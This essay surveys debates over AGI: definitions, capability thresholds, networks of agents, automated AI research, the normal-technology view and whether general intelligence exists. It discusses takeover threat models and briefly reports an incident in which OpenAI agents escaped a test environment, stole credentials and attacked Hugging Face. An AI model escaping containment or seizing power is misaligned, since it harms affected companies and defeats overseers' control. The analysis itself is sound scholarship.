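In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and he locates the danger where all three meet. He described some systems of early 2025 as highly capable but narrow, some as general but in need of constant oversight, and some as autonomous but limited in scope. He wants companies to build tools that don't combine all three properties. Aguirre and Carlsmith would disagree about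 an autonomous agent that was superhuman at hacking and little else. It would lack the generality that Aguirre's definition requires, but it could meet all of Carlsmith's conditions if it understood enough about the world.

Bengio and colleagues also think developers can separate agency from intelligence. They say a system's degree of agency depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, which are the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but can't act on the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely various answers are. It could be very general, but they expect it to be safer than an agent because it wouldn't pursue goals of its own.

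Murray's argument has a gap because the systems he cited were narrow as well as passive. Bengio and colleagues consider the two properties separately. They predict that a broad system without goals should be safe and that a narrow system with goals is unlikely to escape control on its own. In their view, the danger therefore requires both breadth and agency. These predictions remain untested because their paper offers a research plan for the Scientist AI rather than a working system.

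One reason to put capability first, even if both properties are necessary, is that capability tends to bring agency with it. The forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* argues that people will turn AI tools into agents because agents can do more for them. One commenter objects that language models became intelligent while showing little agency, which AI safety theorists had not predicted. Another replies that in June 2020 somebody took only a few weeks to connect an OpenAI model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Both comments fit the view of Morris and colleagues that rising capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible. To the extent that this holds, measuring capability also gives early warning of autonomy. Capability would be a poor guide to autonomy if a government or an industry restrained autonomy while capability kept rising.

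### How high the threshold is, and how sharp

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, mostly avoid the term AGI. They explain why in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "superhuman AI" to mean a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, even if top humans still win at a few tasks. A "superintelligence" would be so far ahead that even groups of humans couldn't compete with it in any practically important domain. They suspect that an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent.

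They base their case on three claims that they regard as simple: AI will at some point acquire whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities; it will then surpass humans; and powerful systems will probably pursue goals stubbornly, because doing so is useful for many tasks. The conclusion depends on the claim about goals as much as on the claims about intelligence. Bengio and colleagues think that developers can build very capable systems without stubborn goals, and a reader who agrees could accept the other two claims and still reject the conclusion.

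Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for systems up to "Exceptional AGI", the 99th-percentile level in the framework of Morris and colleagues, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. They see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing the human level, but they think they can plan in stages because they assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't jump far if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test their safety methods on each generation before relying on them for the next. Progress could still be extremely fast, because the assumption relates capabilities to inputs, not calendar time.

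*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, another forum post, rejects this kind of planning. It argues that general intelligence is all or nothing, and that safety methods refined on earlier systems will fail once a generally intelligent one appears. The post compares general intelligence with Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation, which a set of rules either has or lacks. The analogy shows that some abilities have sharp boundaries, but not that general intelligence is one of them.

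The post also acknowledges that a newly general system might rely on its general reasoning so little that nobody would notice the change. Researchers who experimented on it would mostly learn about its older, specialised parts. People might therefore have no warning, even if the change inside the system were sharp.

The threshold argument does not need a sharp boundary. Bengio and colleagues expect that there may be no definite "AGI moment", only risks that rise steadily as abilities such as persuasion and hacking improve. Carlsmith has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that there is one. He set his own threshold low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. A sharp boundary would change how much people could learn by trial and error before the stakes became too high.

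### Whether a vague term can mark a real difference

Some critics think the concept of AGI is so vague that it is worthless. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, calls it undefinable and doubts that it will ever be useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply from the history of chess. Nobody can name the day when computers began to play chess at a human level, because the answer depends on which humans and what counts as playing at their level. But that day had certainly passed by the time a program could crush the world champion. Some cases are clear even when the boundary is blurred. Nobody can say exactly how deep a river must be before it is too dangerous to wade across, but a person who can't swim still has good reason to care whether the water is ankle-deep or over their head.

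This answers Togelius better than it answers the policy researcher Helen Toner, who grants that fuzzy concepts can be useful. In a 2026 essay she compares AGI to a cloud. When AI was far from every definition, the word pointed listeners in roughly the right direction. The best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. She notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. The river comparison is little help when today's systems are themselves the borderline cases. Anyone applying a contract or a law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would have to decide exactly the cases on which the definitions disagree.

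So the reply supports the distinction between limited and very capable systems, but not the use of the term "AGI". Toner recommends naming the specific milestone that a speaker expects to change things. Her examples include fully automated AI research and development, and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips. Self-sufficiency bears directly on irreversible catastrophe because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a rogue system would depend on human industry until robots became as dexterous and common as people.

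### AI that automates AI research

Bengio and colleagues explain that if an AI system became as good as the best researchers at an AI company, the company could run many copies of it on the computers used to train it. These copies would speed up work on the next generation of AI, which would do the research better still. When the process no longer needs people, it becomes recursive self-improvement.

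A system might reach this point well before it was fully general. AI research consists largely of programming, designing experiments and interpreting results, and a system could do all of this while remaining poor at persuasion or biology. In the five-skills example, such a system would have a 0.07 chance of taking control. But if it built a successor with a 0.9 chance at every skill, the successor's chance would be 0.59. Missing skills would limit the danger only until the system, or the company running it, found a way to add them.

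Aguirre calls the point at which AI systems match human AI researchers a "critical threshold" and wrote in March 2025 that a runaway had arguably already begun. Shah and colleagues say only that a runaway feedback loop is plausible, citing research on models of economic growth. They conclude that people might have very little time to notice and fix new problems, so AI systems may have to take on more of the safety work themselves.

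Carlsmith points out that feedback loops can peter out. Suppose each generation of AI improves the next, but each improvement is only 80% as large as the one before. The total improvement will then never exceed five times the first one. If each improvement is instead 110% as large, the total grows without limit. The outcome depends on whether progress gets harder faster than the researchers get better.

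Bottlenecks could also slow it down. Carlsmith mentions computing power, data, and experiments that have to wait for real-world results. If programming takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. Even if programming took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. So the share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of how close the company is to automating its research.

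The same caution applies to accounts of AI doing research. Jack Clark's research agents, which worked while he was hiking, automated part of a researcher's job but did not produce a better AI system. Bengio and colleagues cite evaluations from 2024 in which Anthropic's Claude matched or beat good human programmers on tasks of a few hours, while people remained better at longer ones. Those results are too old to show what current systems can do, but they suggest that measuring how long a research project an AI system can complete without needing a person to step in is a better test than counting lines of code.

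Carlsmith does not assume an explosion in capabilities, and he thinks serious risks could arise without one. But rapid automation of research would make the problem he describes worse, because it would shorten the time between the first warning shots and the arrival of systems that no longer give any warning.

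## Two views that reject the choice

In the arguments so far, the spread of agents and the arrival of general capability are separate events. Some researchers at Google DeepMind think they could be the same event, because a large enough network of limited agents might do everything people expect of an AGI. Other writers think neither event determines much of the risk, because harm depends mainly on what people and institutions do with AI.

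### A general system made of limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build such a system as a single model and can then test and correct it. Tomašev and colleagues think general capability may appear first in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They call such a group a patchwork AGI.

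Their argument starts from the uneven capability of AI models, which may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on a simple one. They wrote in December 2025 that no single model came close to having the full range of human cognitive skills, and that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since reported much longer horizons for newer models, which weakens this premise.

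Agents also have different strengths and weaknesses, because developers give them different tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work). An agent can therefore delegate a task it does badly to one that does it well. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, Agent A divides up the work of producing a financial report. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, and Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together the agents can analyse a company's finances, which none of them could do alone.

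The example explains delegation well, but it doesn't show that delegation is necessary. Agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all those tools to one agent. Cost is a better reason to expect networks. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a day, a frontier model costs $2 per task, and a specialist model can handle 950 of the tasks for 10 cents each. Using the frontier model for everything costs $2,000 a day, while using the specialist for those 950 tasks and the frontier model for the other 50 costs $195. Firms would have good reason to buy many cheap specialists and a router that sends each task to the right model.

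Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to keep some advantage even if frontier models become much cheaper, but the advantage could be small. If the frontier model's price fell to 12 cents, the firm would pay $120 without specialists and $101 with them, and the $19 saving might not cover the cost of running the router.

A network also needs a way for agents to find and instruct one another. Tomašev and colleagues think that shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let software from different developers connect, may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting an agent remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later. If it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

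This hypothesis connects Murray's question to the one he rejected, since the spread of agents would produce general capability. Like Hammond and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents can have goals that differ from those of its members, much as a corporation can. Murray's worry about unknown preferences would then apply to the network as well as to each agent.

### No clear moment of arrival

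A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network may have no owner and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, over a broad enough range of subjects to count as general. The breadth requirement matters because the four agents with their financial report already meet the rest of the test. To apply it, they would monitor:

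- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the most capable groups can complete
- how often new collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable clusters of agents form that exchange large amounts of information, which they call "intelligence cores"

The test is harder to apply if a network hires people, such as a human expert for a narrow job or someone to do physical work. Tomašev and colleagues admit that allowing human help could make the idea trivial, since people and AI systems together can already do almost anything people can. They would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. That standard excludes an ordinary company whose staff direct many agents, but it might include a company whose agents direct the staff.

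They think the change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduces software that is much better at assigning tasks. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which either can happen. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go first or defer. If both go first, each loses a point. If both defer, each gets 3 points, but either could have got 6 by going first. If only one goes first, it gets 6 points and the other gets 2. Agents without roles end up choosing each option half the time and average 2.5 points, while agents that know who should go first average 4.

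Each agent has a record of its past behaviour, which the others can read imperfectly. An agent that looks more like a leader than its partner goes first, and this makes its record look even more like a leader's. The strength of this feedback is measured by a "loop gain", the product of four factors: how long the records last, how well agents reason from them, how clearly they can read them, and how strong the shared conventions are. Chance differences between agents fade when the gain is below 1 and grow into lasting roles when it is above 1. Because the factors multiply, a modest change in one can shift the whole population from one outcome to the other. For example, a 20% improvement in any one factor would raise a gain of 0.9 to 1.08.

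Agents that meet in many kinds of situation have a separate threshold for each. If the thresholds are far apart, roles appear one after another and an observer can follow the change, but if they are close together, many roles appear at once. Puelma Touzel also proposes a way to predict which pattern will occur, based on how the agents' records vary before the roles appear. The model shows that a division of labour can emerge abruptly, but its agents choose between only two actions, so it does not show that general intelligence would emerge as well.

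### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

The idea of distributed general capability predates today's agents. Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each limited to a task, than from a single agent. A translation service would translate a document and stop, and a design service would produce a design for an engineer to consider. Together, these services could surpass people in every field without any of them pursuing a long-term goal.

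The best-known reply to this kind of proposal, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), predates Drexler's report. Its pseudonymous author, Gwern Branwen, argued that economic pressure favours agents over tools, because a tool must wait for a person to read its output and decide what to do. If the tool takes one minute and the person ten, a firm that lets the system act by itself will work eleven times as fast. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can learn more efficiently by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run.

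Gwern was right that developers would want agents, and Tomašev and colleagues start from the rapid deployment of agents. But Gwern's argument is about whether systems will act on their own, and Drexler also predicted that capability would be divided among many systems. A firm can want a thousand specialised services that each act without supervision. Patchwork AGI is roughly what remains of Drexler's forecast if Gwern is right about agency. It is less reassuring than the original forecast because Drexler's services would mostly have left decisions to people.

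### Intelligence as a social product

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further than Tomašev and colleagues. They think it is almost certainly wrong to imagine a single mind improving itself until it is godlike, because intelligence has always been partly a property of groups. They describe earlier leaps in intelligence as new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let people build on what others had discovered. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, but the accounting system worked anyway.

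They also cite experiments on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning resembled a debate between distinct perspectives that questioned and corrected one another. The researchers strengthened this pattern and concluded from the results that it contributes to the models' advantage on hard problems. No one had trained the models to debate, and similar behaviour increased when training rewarded only correct answers.

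This is evidence about reasoning, but it does little to show that future AI will consist of many systems rather than one. The debates took place inside one model at a time, and one developer can train, test and switch off such a model. If a good reasoner is always a society internally, then a single superhuman system would be one too, and Carlsmith's argument about power would apply to it unchanged. The historical argument is similarly limited, because it shows only that groups have been the usual source of greater intelligence among humans, whose brains can't be enlarged or copied.

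Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually with trillions of them. They worry that a focus on a single runaway mind will lead governments to try to prevent a technology that may never exist. They would rather build institutions for agents, with defined roles that work regardless of who fills them, like judge and attorney in a courtroom. Their forecast of the number of agents could be right even if their theory of intelligence is wrong, because low copying costs are enough to produce very large numbers.

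### Whether firms will want a network

Many people who forecast AI's effects expect a "remote drop-in worker", a single system that does an employee's job much as the employee did. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* defends the patchwork hypothesis against this view but also gives a good case for the drop-in worker. Firms already have procedures for permissions, accountability, compliance and budgets, which make it easier to insert an agent into an existing job than to redesign the work around a network.

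The essay answers that people often mistake a new technology for a better version of an old one, as when they thought of television as radio with pictures. A drop-in worker would write code, look for bugs and write the documentation, one after another. In a network, one agent could draft the design while a second looked for flaws in it and a third checked it against regional data laws. The essay argues that real capability comes from such relationships between agents, so a search for the AI equivalent of one employee will miss it.

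This is a reason to expect networks eventually. But the objection is about what firms will buy first, and the patchwork hypothesis depends on the order. If a single general model reaches the market before capable networks do, the patchwork will describe how people use AGI after it arrives. The essay itself reports that some observers already regard Claude Opus 4.5, working inside Anthropic's coding tool, as an early form of AGI.

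Networks also lose reliability at each handoff. The financial report takes five steps, counting Agent A's work at the beginning and the end. If each step is right 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, about 77% of the reports will be right. Agents that check each other could make up for this, but it would take experiments to find out whether they do.

### One capable system, copied many times

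The two questions can also merge if general capability comes first and large numbers follow. Training a model takes far more computation than running it for an hour, so the computers that trained it can run many copies. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

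The calculation divides the computation used in training by the computation one copy needs to run for a year (about 32 million seconds). The table uses round numbers to show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Operations used in training | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | about 3.2 million |
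| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | about 320,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ | about 3,200 |

The results range from the population of a large country to that of a small town. They also depend on the developer using all its computers to run copies, though it would probably want some to train the next model. But even the smallest figure would be a large research staff, and a developer could buy more hardware once the copies had proved useful.

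Copies of one model would work together more easily than people do. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information very quickly, that copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, and that a coordinator could deal with every agent directly instead of through layers of management. Evans and colleagues describe agents that already split into copies to work on parts of a hard problem, then combine the results. The drawback is that a shared flaw could make all the copies fail on the same day, as in the earlier example of 1,000 agents.

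So the spread of agents can lead to general capability, or the reverse, and either way neither question can be answered fully without the other. The warning signs would differ. If a single model comes first, its developer can test it before making copies, and somebody chooses when the dangerous period begins. If a patchwork of agents comes first, they will already be at work in thousands of firms when the network becomes general, and there may be nobody who can test or delay it.

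### AI as normal technology

Both routes assume that large effects will soon follow once AI becomes highly capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will transform society, but their definition of "normal" includes transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

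Some people who reject the choice distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, from its power, which is how much it can change in the world. Power depends on the money, passwords, machinery and legal authority at the system's disposal. A model that could run an electricity grid has no power over one until a utility connects it. Forecasting capability is therefore different from forecasting harm, and people can limit a system's power without limiting its capability.

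They also expect adoption to be slow. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that many bottlenecks lie between rising capability and its effects, good or bad, and that getting through them will take decades. Suppose a company releases a model that can do any office job, and each year a tenth of the firms that have not yet reorganised around it do so. About 10% of firms will have changed after one year, 41% after five and 65% after ten. Nobody looking at the economy could tell which year the model was released.

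This reasoning underlies Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). In *At a glance*, a list of their writings, they sum up its thesis as "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They agree with Murray that the arrival of AGI is the wrong thing to ask about. They disagree that the world will stop being analysable, because firms would adopt agents gradually too and could learn from the failures of the first ones.

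Slow adoption limits harms that arise from widespread use, such as the hypothetical cascade through cloud providers, power utilities and cars described on Schneier's site. But it does nothing about harms that begin before anyone has adopted the system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when they had no customers. They had found a way out of the test environment, which gave them more power than anyone had intended. Carlsmith fears that more capable systems will routinely gain power in this way. If they do, the gap between capability and power will shrink as capability rises.

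Narayanan and Kapoor's side can answer that people failed to contain the model. A vendor's proxy that was supposed to isolate the test gave it a route to the internet. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*, report that the Duke professor David Hoffman sees the incident as a failure of governance rather than a case of "rogue AI". Hoffman is right that better controls might have prevented the attack. But an ordinary program with the same access would not have stolen credentials and moved into another company's systems, so an explanation of the incident has to include both the poor controls and the agents' behavior.

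### What would make AI abnormal

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) later defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but does not believe that any lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

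Narayanan returned to the subject in a Substack note after Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its AI research Claude leads. He lists steps that people tend to confuse: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating whole processes, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion. Reaching one does not guarantee the next. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people and release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise.

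Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. They don't have to check every task if the process as a whole gives them enough opportunities to intervene. He thinks they could lose that control under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. He is conceding that, even on the normal-technology view, one development in AI research could matter as much as the threshold theorists say. But the limit he sets depends on whether people still take part in the process, and a company could keep them in it however capable its models became.

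According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, a METR study from November 2026 found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post from the same month, quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the old one.

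In September, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The study counts against that claim, but not against his other points, including that each advance in AI research tends to be harder than the last. In Narayanan's series of steps, the study would put Anthropic at faster progress, two steps short of an intelligence explosion.

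Outsiders can't check the study properly. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions several sceptics, including Séb Krier, one of the researchers behind the patchwork hypothesis. Some objected to the lack of rigour, and others thought Anthropic's spending on computing power was driving the improvement. METR says it could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but spending on computing also pays for experiments and running models.

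### AGI as an illusion

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the idea of AGI in the journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls it an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *did agi write this paper* (2024), which announced an earlier version, lists three fallacies he finds in predictions of doom. One is the belief that a machine could have general intelligence comparable to a person's. Another is anthropomorphism, or attributing human-like goals, desires and a wish for self-preservation to machines. The third concerns the power that superior calculating ability is supposed to bring.

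Mueller's charge of anthropomorphism would count against both AGI, which Murray dismissed, and agents with preferences of their own, which worried him. The charge is fair against writers who assume that any intelligent machine will want to live. It works less well against Carlsmith's argument that power helps with almost any objective, because staying switched on helps too. Similarly, a chess program protects its king because that helps it win, and nobody attributes this to a fear of death.

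Mueller's point about calculation is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Both hold that intelligence alone doesn't supply factories, money or authority. The reply to both is that hacking and persuasion are ways to turn intelligence into power. How well they work against wary people is an empirical question, and calling the belief that intelligence brings power a fallacy doesn't settle it.

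Mueller could be right that talk of AGI distorts policy even if he is wrong about the technology. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, makes a similar complaint about the word "superintelligence", which President Trump had just urged the United Nations to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Sinha thinks such terms misdirect public concern, and objects to utopian promises as much as to panic about rogue machines. Misleading terms can lead to bad laws, but Carlsmith's conditions and Toner's milestones describe the danger without relying on either word, so dropping those words would not remove the argument.

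### Catastrophe without machine agency

If people control how AI is used, they can also use it for harm. Carlsmith's argument requires advanced capability, planning and an understanding of power, but these need not all come from one system. An intelligence agency could have a model that is superb at hacking, persuasion and analysis but acts only when prompted. The agency's officers would choose the targets, decide when to act and respond to setbacks. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had no goals of its own, but it damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges because people had spent years planning the attack. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe in this way before either AGI or a world full of autonomous agents exists.

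Some people are already trying to misuse capable models. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, mentions a September report in which Anthropic described criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. People who can design a weapon may not be able to build one that works, so the report is better evidence of intent than of danger. But the number of people with access matters, as the number of agents does, because more attempts make it more likely that one succeeds.

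Carlsmith could object that the officers and their model, counted together, have all three of his properties, so the case still fits his account of what makes a system dangerous. But it matters that the agency lies with people, because governments can deter, arrest or cut off people in ways that don't work on software. Conspirators also leave traces when they communicate, and they can direct only a limited number of operations at once. These limits make human misuse easier to contain than the kind of system Carlsmith fears, although it may arrive sooner. The limits are weaker when a single act can do the damage, as with an engineered virus, or when the government itself is misusing AI.

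The misuse argument is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. It supports their view that human choices matter more than machine agency, but it makes capability important again, since a model that can't answer questions about biology is useless to a bioterrorist. Slow adoption offers little protection, because a hospital needs training, contracts and legal approval before it can rely on a new model, while a criminal needs only an account. Attackers may therefore be better equipped than defenders for some time after a dangerous ability appears.

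They answer that no one can build the protection entirely into the model. Their March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and the model often can't tell which. Someone who wants to build the virus still needs materials and equipment, and the firms that sell them may be able to find out who is buying.

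## Whether there is one general intelligence

Many risks depend on a model's particular skills. A bioterrorist, for example, would care about its skill at biology but not at chess. Murray went further and denied that there is any one type of general intelligence. His denial raises a conceptual question, whether it makes sense to call any mind general, and an empirical one, whether the skills of AI systems rise and fall together.

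### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, make the most detailed conceptual case. People call human intelligence general because an educated adult can do many different things, or because people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular because each defines generality by the tasks people happen to do, and people do those tasks well.

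Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Computer programs beat him, and writing one that does is not particularly hard. In their view, he is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. Evolution prepared people for walking and finding their way around, which are hard for machines, but left them poor at many tasks that machines do easily.

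They then require any definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and assessable. A definition that requires strong performance on every computable task isn't feasible for a machine with finite resources. One based on human breadth isn't consistent, because it labels something specialised as "general". OpenAI's definition isn't assessable, because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. They would replace generality with adaptability, measured by how quickly a system learns new skills.

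Their own target does not clearly pass these tests. It also includes useful tasks that people can't do, so it is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. They admit they have not defined usefulness precisely, and anyone measuring speed of learning still has to choose which tasks to include.

LeCun made the same argument more bluntly on a podcast in 2025, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved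 for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people aren't general in either sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Hassabis's point about Turing machines is weaker than his point about chess. An old laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. But his critics set a standard for generality that nothing could meet. A general hospital doesn't treat every illness, yet the name still usefully distinguishes it from an eye clinic. The two sides agree that human abilities are limited but much broader than those of a chess program. They disagree mostly about whether to call that breadth "general", and that choice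 doesn't affect how dangerous a broad system would be.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997). It holds that no learning or optimisation method works best on every possible problem.

Suppose somebody has tasted ten red berries, all bitter, and has to predict whether two more, A and B, are bitter. There are four possibilities. The table gives the number of correct predictions in each case, then two averages.

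| Prediction | Both bitter | Only A bitter | Only B bitter | Neither bitter | Average if all four are equally likely | Average if "both bitter" has a 70% chance and the others 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bitter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Only A bitter | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only B bitter | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neither bitter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

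If all four possibilities are equally likely, every prediction gets one berry right on average, so tasting the first ten didn't improve the predictions. More generally, the theorem shows that a sophisticated learning method does no better than guessing when its results are averaged over every way the unseen cases could turn out.

However, in the real world some patterns are more likely than others. Berries from the same bush tend to taste alike, which is why the last column favours the obvious prediction. If every pattern were equally likely, past experience would be useless and no animal could learn anything. Although the theorem rules out a method that is best in every conceivable world, a method can still do well on most of the problems that arise in this one, which is all most people mean by general intelligence.

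The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over all possible proteins in all possible worlds, a program that specialises in proteins does no better than guessing. Specialists and generalists both succeed by exploiting regularities, but those a generalist exploits apply more widely.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument about resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an unlimited number of tasks will have almost none for each. They expect a system that predicts protein structures and also folds laundry to be worse at predicting structures than a specialist. This argument is convincing if the tasks have nothing in common, but many tasks share skills. Someone who learns arithmetic for accounting can use it in physics. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for a model's capacity.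 Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

### A formula for universal intelligence

If equal weights for all possible worlds make every learner equally good, a measure of intelligence needs unequal ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed weights that favour simple environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

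The sum covers every computable environment μ whose rewards stay within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Half the possible reward in the simpler environment therefore adds 512 times as much to the score as a perfect result in the more complex one, although complex environments are much more numerous.

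The formula gives simpler environments more weight, a version of Occam's razor. It also treats all success as reward. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher. The formula ignores computing time, so an agent that needed a billion years for each move could get a perfect score. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, so any practical test has to approximate it.

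Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well across all computable environments. This is a good objection to making a perfect score the goal of AI research, but the formula can still rank imperfect systems.

So we can define a single general intelligence without contradiction. But the ranking depends on the weights, and someone who cared about different environments would choose different weights. Murray is right to the extent that no set of weights is mathematically the correct one.

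### Whether benchmark scores rise together

If the same AI systems did best on almost every task, any sensible weighting of the tasks would give much the same ranking. *Benchmark correlations*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This agreement is the rationale for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Each value of the index corresponds to an expected score on each benchmark.

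Researchers can also calculate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying dimension accounts for. If every pair of k benchmarks correlates at r, the main dimension accounts for a share of (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. That share is 8% for 12 uncorrelated benchmarks and 81% for 12 that correlate at 0.79. A strong general factor therefore just means that the scores are highly correlated.

Early studies disagreed about how strong the general factor was. Kearns (2026) describes two of them in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one factor on which every benchmark depended heavily, alongside a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead reduced benchmark scores to a few dimensions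 and used these to predict how models would perform, including on tasks for agents.

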